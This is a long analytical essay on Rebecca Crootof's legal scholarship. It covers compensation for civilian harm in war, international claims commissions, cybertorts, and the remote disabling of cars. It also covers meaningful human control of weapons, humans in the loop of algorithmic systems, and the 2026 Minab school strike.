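Defences may be substantive or procedural. Contributory negligence, which Crootof allowed in 2016, is substantive because it concerns the victim's own conduct. A time limit is procedural and defeats even a strong claim. Abraham favours time limits because they encourage the parties to collect and keep evidence. Cases where the enemy has put the depot among houses are more difficult. If the depot's location were a complete defence, the family would go uncompensated because of the enemy's decision. A fairer rule might make the attacker pay and let it recover a share from the enemy.

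The usual remedy would be money for expenses such as funerals, prostheses, medical treatment and repairs. Crootof says that payment also acknowledges the loss. The amounts are hard to set when there are thousands of victims. In February 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct there, using lump sums for whole categories of damage. As Abraham recounts, the court did not explain how it calculated these sums, and one judge described them as "snatched from thin air". The award went to the Congolese state, and no injured person had a right to a share.

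### The commission for Ukraine

States often handle mass claims by creating a commission for a single conflict. The current example is the International Claims Commission for Ukraine. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised that Russia must make reparation for its invasion and recommended a register of the damage. That register is now taking claims. On 16 December 2025, 34 states and the European Union signed a convention creating the commission to decide them. Just Security describes the commission as an independent administrative body within the Council of Europe and reports that the convention needs 25 ratifications.

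It is still well short of that number. h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, reported a total of nine states and the EU after the Netherlands ratified on 15 September 2026. Forty states had signed. A preparatory committee under Dutch leadership has been working since February, and the commission is to sit in The Hague. Meanwhile, the register has opened new categories, including claims by companies and by people who lost their jobs.

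Crootof welcomed the idea in 2022 but thought it too narrow. A commission for one war lets victims who have the world's sympathy, such as a Ukrainian mother, file claims, but leaves out others, such as Khadr. The plan as Crootof described it also covers only harm arising from Russia's actions, so it would exclude a family killed by a lawful Ukrainian strike.

The Ukrainian case comes close to the wider definition of a war tort in one respect. The legal scholar Adil Haque argues that because the invasion was unlawful, Russia may owe compensation even for attacks that complied with humanitarian law. Abraham thinks the International Court of Justice has supported this only for harm in occupied territory. If Haque is right, an aggressor that bombed the depot would owe compensation for the family's deaths under existing law, but to their state rather than their relatives. A state that carried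 out the same strike in self-defence would owe nothing.

### Is a lawful strike a wrong?

Abraham's main criticism is that Crootof transfers tort law from peace to war without adapting it. Crootof reasons that people may lawfully keep a dog or put on a fireworks show and still have to pay for the injuries that result, so states could likewise pay for lawful attacks. Abraham replies that the owner pays because the bite is a wrong, even though keeping the dog is not. In peacetime nobody may injure others without consent or authority, whereas war is partly intended to injure people, and the law of war determines which injuries are wrongs. Abraham therefore considers a system that compensates every civilian loss over-inclusive, and also sees a contradiction in treating the same deaths as both permissible collateral damage and a wrongful loss that requires reparation.

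Abraham's note instead proposes that states be liable to each other, and only for breaches of the law of war. Individuals would sue in national courts, an idea Abraham (2019) had already developed in *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*. On this view, the relatives of the family beside the depot were harmed but not wronged. They might still receive a voluntary payment like those made by Canada, Israel and the United States, but would have no right to one.

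The charge of contradiction goes too far. In a 1910 Minnesota case that Abraham cites, a shipowner kept a vessel tied to a dock during a storm. The court thought this was justified but still made the owner pay for the damage to the dock. A state could owe money for a justified strike on the same principle. Abraham accepts that this rule could apply in war but suggests limiting it to a state's own subjects, since otherwise any loss in war, even one suffered by enemy soldiers, might require payment. This worry is about the rule's scope, and limiting payment to civilians would partly address it.

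Abraham has a better case on the name. Calling a lawful strike a "war tort" suggests that the state did wrong, and governments may be more willing to pay when they don't have to admit fault, as with Iran Air Flight 655. Crootof's 2022 article suggested two complementary systems, one to prove fault in adversarial proceedings and one to pay without a finding of fault. Abraham calls this "apt" and accepts that there can be good practical reasons to compensate losses that are not wrongs, as workers' compensation does. On this two-system proposal, the two scholars disagree mainly about whether the no-fault system belongs to tort law.

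### Would payment make war easier, and would states agree to it?

A rich state might treat tort damages as a fee for killing civilians. Crootof answers that war torts would exist alongside war crimes and state responsibility, so paying the victims of a massacre would not protect anyone from prosecution. States now owe nothing for the harm caused by lawful strikes, and requiring them to pay would not give them permission they lacked. A government that has paid may still find it politically easier to refuse an investigation. Public findings on each claim would make refusing harder, but a commission that pays quickly may not produce them.

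Crootof also expects less direct deterrence than the 2016 argument for strict liability implied. According to Abraham, she doubted in her 2022 article that the new regime would directly make states more careful, and relied more on indirect incentives. Centralised claims would show which practices kill civilians, but any improvement would depend on armed forces using that information to change those practices.

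War torts could also burden states that fight lawfully. Suppose an army retaking its own city from an invader kills 2,000 civilians in lawful strikes, while the invader's attacks kill 500. If compensation is $100,000 per death, the defender owes $200 million and the invader $50 million. The defender might expose its own soldiers to more risk to avoid killing civilians, or leave the city occupied. The invader could increase the defender's bill by hiding among civilians.

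Crootof's argument implies that someone must bear the loss in any case. At present civilians do, though they are the least able to prevent it. That is a good reason for someone else to pay, but not necessarily the defender. Under Haque's reading, the invader would pay for the harm caused by its own lawful strikes, and a treaty could make it pay for the harm caused by the defender's lawful strikes too. States could also pay into a common fund, which would separate compensation from blame but weaken each state's incentive to reduce harm.

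All of this requires states to join. Crootof conceded in 2022 that a permanent institution "may seem impossibly ambitious", but added that a year earlier nobody had taken seriously the idea of trying the leaders of a permanent member of the Security Council for aggression. The Ukraine convention shows that governments will set up institutions for compensation, but the Dutch government's record of the treaty, Verdragenbank's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, does not list Russia as a signatory. The governments that signed expect somebody else to pay, so their support for the commission is poor evidence that they would accept claims over their own lawful attacks, as war torts would require.

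### The Sony hack

Crootof had already extended liability to lawful acts in her work on hacking. In 2014 a North Korean group called the Guardians of Peace broke into the servers of Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The hackers published unreleased films, private emails and employees' medical information. In *International Cybertorts*, Crootof (2018) cites estimates of $80 million in direct damage and more than $120 million in indirect damage.

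The United States publicly blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but never said that the hack violated international law. President Obama called it "cyber-vandalism". Crootof suspects that states avoid calling such operations unlawful because the precedent might restrict their own hackers. Most experts did not consider the hack an armed attack, and prosecutors could charge the hackers but not the state behind them.

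She therefore proposed recognizing international cybertorts, which are acts that use, infect or undermine a computer system, a network or the internet and cause "significant transboundary harm". A state would still be responsible for its wrongful acts, but it would also be liable for the harmful consequences of its lawful ones. This liability draws on an existing principle about harm that crosses borders. Under it, the United States could have sought compensation from North Korea for Sony's losses without proving a breach of international law.

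The victim state would be the claimant here. Crootof wants it to be compensated, but she also wants to give it a response that does not escalate the conflict and to leave governments some room to experiment in cyberspace. She left open what counts as significant harm and whether liability should be strict. North Korea would probably not pay even if a tribunal ordered it to. The category would be more useful between states that trade with each other and want to settle a dispute without calling each other lawbreakers.

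### The car that will not start

Companies can also cause harm at a distance. Lenders once had to negotiate with customers who missed a car payment, and usually repossessed the car only after two or three missed payments. In *Introducing the Internet of Torts*, Crootof describes how car companies now use a "starter interrupt device" to disable a car remotely within days of a missed payment. Someone who then needs to get to a hospital may be unable to start the car.

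*The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019) applies the same concern to alarm systems and implanted medical devices that a company can switch off. The company may have a contractual right to do this, so the harm may again result from lawful conduct. Automation adds to the risk. Public Citizen's *Crootof paper on the legal consequences of repossessions by cars* summarises her later work on a 2023 patent application by Ford, which described a car that could drive itself away from a customer in default. Such a car could injure its owner or a passer-by even if nobody at the company meant it to.

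A company is in some ways an easier defendant than a state. Ordinary courts can hear the case without its consent, it usually has no sovereign immunity, and damages reduce its profits. Its main protection is the contract. Unlike the family beside the depot, the car buyer accepted terms that may permit the shutdown and limit the company's liability. Crootof argues that current contract and tort law protect companies too much, and proposes new rules of products liability, which governs harm from products, and fiduciary duties, which would require a company to act in the interests of people who depend on it. National judges and legislatures can make these changes, whereas war torts need an agreement between governments.

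### A gap in the law, or a bad answer?

Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, offer a general method for problems like these. BJ Ard is a law professor at the University of Wisconsin. They distinguish three kinds of legal uncertainty that new technology can create:

- Application uncertainty is doubt about which rule covers a case. There may be a gap, where no rule clearly applies, or an overlap, where several do.
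- Normative uncertainty arises when a rule clearly applies but its result now seems wrong or no longer serves its purpose.
- Institutional uncertainty is doubt about which body should decide.

Lawmakers can then extend existing law, create new law or reassess the whole legal regime. Crootof and Ard have since published a free coursebook on technology law with a framework for analysing such questions. The University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026) describes it as the first open-access coursebook in the field.

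Applying the method to the sinking of the cruise ship helps explain why Crootof's proposal changed. In 2016 she treated state liability mainly as a matter of application and wanted to extend state responsibility to the machine's act. But if the machine's mistake was reasonable and therefore lawful, existing law already leaves the loss with the victims. The uncertainty is then normative, and extending the old rule does not remove it. A special rule for autonomous weapons could compensate the passengers' families, but it would leave out the family beside the depot. In her 2022 proposal, Crootof reassesses the regime for both. She leaves the institutional question open, since a national court, a commission or an international tribunal could hear the claims.

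## Human oversight and responsibility before a system is used

War torts would compensate people after a weapon has harmed them. States at the Geneva talks have mainly looked for ways to prevent such harm, and the idea with the widest support is that weapons should stay under "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase with a briefing paper for the May 2014 meeting. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, attributes the phrase's success partly to the difficulty of saying what is uniquely worrying about autonomous weapons when armies already use so many. Delegates could endorse the phrase without settling that question.

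### Control with a legal minimum

Governments could endorse meaningful human control while meaning different things by it. One might require a person to approve everything the weapon does, another might require only that a person can veto its actions, and a third might think that writing the program is enough. Only the extremes are clear. A well-trained officer who studies and approves every strike has meaningful control, and an untrained one who presses a button whenever a red light comes on does not.

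In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of these weapons, set three conditions: full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a quick way to call off the attack. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for less. Its definition requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. The think tank noted that people have fired without a live view of the target since at least the time of the catapult. Gunners firing an ordinary artillery shell often cannot watch the target area and can never call the shell back, so they fail the committee's conditions but can meet the think tank's.

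Crootof thinks some vagueness in law is useful because states find it easier to agree first on a general principle, such as everyone's right to life, and argue later about what it means for a specific issue, such as capital punishment. Weapons law already works this way. It bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and when campaigners said the ban covered landmines, the United States replied that self-deactivating mines were different.

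But Crootof wants existing humanitarian law to set a minimum. However human control is defined, attacks must still comply with distinction and proportionality and the duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Suppose a commander must choose between a guided missile and a piloted bomber. The pilot adds human control, but the missile may be more accurate, need less explosive and put no crew at risk. Crootof would reject any definition of control that ruled out the missile and so increased the danger to soldiers and civilians.

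Her test does not resolve conflicts between the interests of soldiers and civilians. If a warship's crew must confirm each target before the gun fires, the delay may save a fishing boat but lead to sailors' deaths. A navy could cite the danger to its sailors to oppose almost any requirement for human control.

States still disagree about what human control should require. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, a 2024 conference in Vienna that drew people from over 140 countries preferred the term "meaningful human control". But the European Society of International Law's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required* notes that governments also speak of "sufficient" control or "appropriate levels of human judgment". It endorses the African Group's view that the term matters less than the standard it describes.

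Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that requiring human control would resolve many of the moral and legal concerns about autonomous weapons. It notes that some areas of law already require control before imposing liability. Crootof replies that a control requirement would not close the accountability gap, because even a well-informed officer supervising the patrol system that sank the cruise ship would not have acted willfully. The requirement would help in other cases, because an officer with a duty to be informed cannot easily plead ignorance.

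### The trap of adding a person

Lawmakers outside the military also try to make machines safe by adding a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof and the law professors Margot Kaminski of Colorado and Nicholson Price of Michigan cite a survey by the researcher Ben Green of more than forty policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The paper defines a human in the loop as an individual "involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm."

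A doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic program fits this definition, and so does a commander who rejects a target that a computer recommends. The officer who presses the button at every red light also fits, because the definition doesn't require the person to be effective. In 2015 Crootof called weapons with such token supervision effectively autonomous. The 2023 definition includes such supervisors because it is meant for studying how laws actually use people, and laws often give people roles in which they cannot affect the outcome.

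Crootof and colleagues also consider their own definition misleading, since people design every system, choose its data and decide where to use it. Whether a lift has a human in the loop depends on how one describes its task, because it no longer needs an operator to move between floors, but a passenger still decides where to go. The International Committee of the Red Cross defined the loop for weapons as selecting and attacking targets. That definition leaves out the people who build and use software that only recommends targets, although its recommendations can also lead to deaths. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) asks how far the case for human control applies beyond autonomous weapons to other military AI, which armies already use extensively.

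The main error that Crootof and colleagues identify is the "MABA-MABA trap", the assumption that combining humans and machines produces the strengths of both, when the combination also creates new ways to fail. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what "humans excel in" and what "machines excel in". Engineers later preferred "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and the initials of those phrases gave the trap its name. The lists are partly right, since machines are better at repetitive work and people are better at improvising.

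The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had a new navigation system that kept making errors, so its captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this switched off safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station was steering was in very small type. In August 2017 the ship turned unexpectedly and hit another vessel, and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers, and nobody responsible for the technology is known to have faced consequences.

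### Nine reasons to keep a person

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely specify that person's role. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, some more justifiable than others, and one person may have several.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, adapt a general result to an unusual case, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them |
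| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest | A judge explains the length of a prison sentence |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | A human hears a defendant's case even if a program could predict reoffending better |
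| Accountability | Answer for the result | A doctor has the final say on a diagnosis, and the liability |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | An official's sign-off exists mainly to tick a box |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each high-speed trade |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's figures |

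The roles have different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions needs to understand them but doesn't need the power to change them. Someone who is there to take the blame need only be present. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the person shields the technology and its makers from damage. The captain of the *McCain* arguably served this purpose.

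Campaigners for human control over weapons often want a person to catch the machine's mistakes, respect the dignity of the people it may kill, and answer for the deaths. A rule could make someone answer for the deaths without making the machine's mistakes any more likely to be caught.

### What correcting an error takes

Michigan once used a program called MIDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it accused people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its accusations wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, the figure was lower, but still 44%. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap is not an exact measure of the review's effect.

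To review a system better, a reviewer must first know how it fails. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had misled the regulator about an automated flight-control system, so the pilots' training materials contained too little information about it. Boeing later recommended simulator training, after simulator tests showed pilots using the wrong emergency procedures.

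Reviewers also need time to act. In sixteen known crashes, Tesla's driving software switched itself off less than a second before impact, which left the driver formally in control but unable to do anything. People are bad at staying alert when they have to watch a system for long stretches and nothing happens.

The reviewer also needs good information, some of it independent of the machine. Someone who sees only the machine's conclusion, or the faulty data behind it, has little reason to disagree. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. The staff then uncovered the core by mistake.

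Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to overrule the system without risking punishment. Many American states require doctors to consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score says it does not replace a doctor's judgment, but a doctor who ignores it risks prosecution for overprescribing. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disobeyed orders by treating a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, and he was right. A safety system should not depend on someone being willing to disobey orders. However, even justified distrust can reduce safety, as it did when the captain of the *McCain* distrusted his equipment.

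### Rules for the whole system

Regulators in some fields already deal with these problems. American railway rules require designers to keep operators involved for at least thirty minutes at a time, warn them early and place displays close to the controls they affect. Companies must also record how they expect people to perform, so that these expectations can be compared with what happens. After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear regulator made control-room design part of its licensing and issued guidelines that now run to 563 pages. The Food and Drug Administration gives makers of medical devices more general advice because devices and users vary so much, but it requires some makers to test whether the intended users can operate the product.

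Crootof and colleagues contrast these rules with the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act. The draft required the makers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight, but it did not require the organisations using them to train the overseer, provide suitable working conditions or give that person any authority. This left nobody responsible for the person and the machine together. The final Act, adopted in 2024, addressed part of this criticism by requiring these organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It does not apply to purely military systems.

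Their other case study is police use of facial recognition, where a legislator might want a human reviewer to prevent false arrests. They would have the legislator first decide that the reviewer's role is corrective, then look at the surrounding law and institutions, such as constitutional limits on police searches. The legislator would write rules only after that, covering the software's minimum accuracy, the reviewer's training and job security, and regular audits. They doubt that any reviewer would make the police more accountable or reduce racism in policing. They suggest that other measures may work better for such aims, including making those who deploy harmful technology pay for the harm, and cite Crootof's work on war torts for this approach.

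The advice to regulate people and machines together suits the military well, and Bo's point that their errors are hard to separate is another reason to follow it. However, the successful examples come from fields where the aim is simply safety and the regulator is separate from the operator, whereas an army largely writes and enforces its own rules on targeting, and new leaders can drop them. *Humans in the Loop* describes the rules in those fields in detail but does not give accident rates from before and after they were introduced.

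### When code freezes the law

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, considers courts in which human judges share their work with AI. Familiar dangers include a judge trusting the program too much or ignoring it when it is right. The title refers to a slower danger, that the law itself will stop changing. Good oversight of individual decisions may not prevent this.

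Programmers must choose one reading of a rule to automate it. In one experiment, groups of programmers wrote software to enforce speed limits. Given the same driving record, programs that followed the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those that followed its intent issued 1.5. Once officials have adopted a version, inertia and lobbying make it hard to replace, and few people notice that anyone made a choice. Common law develops as judges adapt old rulings and new judges succeed old ones, but a program trained on past cases keeps applying the same patterns until somebody retrains it.

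If the program misreads a document and the judge fails to notice, that is operator error, and better training or a clearer display might prevent it. With lock-in, the program applies the rule as its designers intended and the judge follows the correct procedure, but the rule no longer fits what society considers fair. The power to override the program helps little, because courts would reserve it for unusual cases, and by then the rule usually produces unfair results in ordinary ones.

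Crootof suggests regular retraining, planned expiry dates and a budget for both. She accepts that a society may sometimes want to make a rule hard to erode. Her argument is mainly a forecast, supported by examples from outside the courts, such as an Amazon recruitment program that marked down women because it was trained on past hiring. Statutes and precedents are hard to change too, so how much software adds to the problem depends on how often officials update it. The argument could extend to war, where software that fixed one standard of proportionality would keep applying it after commanders' views had changed.

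### Responsibility during research

Researchers decide even earlier what to build and publish. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers objected because their field expects openness. That October, in an article for Lawfare, Crootof argued that AI research needs responsible publication norms, meaning shared expectations about how to release work that others could misuse. OpenAI released the full model the following month. Releasing a model in stages gives others time to prepare, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find a system's faults.

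In 2024 Crootof became the first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications at DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds early-stage military research. The role involved helping staff consider these implications while a technology was still being developed. Designs are easiest to change at that stage, but people also know the least about how troops will use the technology.

### The school in Minab

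In early 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, describes it as apparently an American strike, dates it to March, and says it killed at least 175 people, mostly schoolgirls. Other reports date it to 28 February, and death tolls vary. An investigation was still under way when Crootof's article appeared on 23 April.

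A few days earlier, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company's defence model a supply chain risk. This public dispute led people to speculate that the model had helped to select the school. The Pentagon has said it used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war, but as of late April nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in this strike. Crootof thinks the likely cause was insufficient or inappropriate data in the process for selecting targets.

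Crootof blames that process and the people who run it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, and later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who made "lethality" his motto, the Pentagon scrapped the policies and cut the posts. Hegseth has said that "war is hell" and that "bad things can happen". Crootof answers that many of these accidents are preventable. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. It also found that special operations succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. She therefore thinks care makes an army more effective.

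Crootof writes that a human in the loop "is not a solution", and she cites the crew of the USS *Vincennes* as people who deferred to a machine. Bad data would be a particular problem for a human reviewer. If the target file wrongly lists a school as a military building, an officer who checks the strike against that file will approve it, however long the check takes. To catch the error, somebody has to look at recent images or ask who uses the building now, which a civilian harm programme can organise.

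Crootof compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, on a medical facility in 2015 and on a misidentified group of civilians in 2021. She attributes both to operators who read ambiguous information as confirming what they expected. These cases support her claim that the problem predates current AI tools. But both strikes happened before the 2022 plan, so they are not evidence that the plan would have saved the children in Minab.

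Crootof concedes much of the opposing view, that AI itself makes such failures worse. She writes that AI magnifies old errors and adds new ones, and that it produces bad results "at unprecedented speed and scale". In an invented example, staff check 200 proposed targets a day, 10% of them wrong, and catch three-quarters of the errors, so five mistaken targets get through. Software then proposes 1,000 targets a day with the same error rate. The same staff have a fifth of the time to check each one and catch only a quarter of the errors, so 75 get through. The number of proposed targets has grown fivefold, but the number of mistaken ones that get through has grown fifteenfold.

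The Pentagon would still be to blame for working at that pace, but "not AI" in Crootof's title is too strong. Crootof's remedy is to redesign the process and use AI only where it is suitable, which requires the institutional commitment she says the Pentagon lacks. Without that commitment, keeping AI out of target selection might protect more people, if the same leaders would respect that limit.

Crootof does not expect companies to enforce an oversight policy. Contractors usually have reason to exaggerate what their products can do, and the government shields them from liability for defects. She instead proposes compensation for accidents in war, an incentive that careless leaders might find harder to remove than an internal policy. Currently, the families in Minab have no legal claim to compensation if the officers who approved the strike reasonably relied on bad data.
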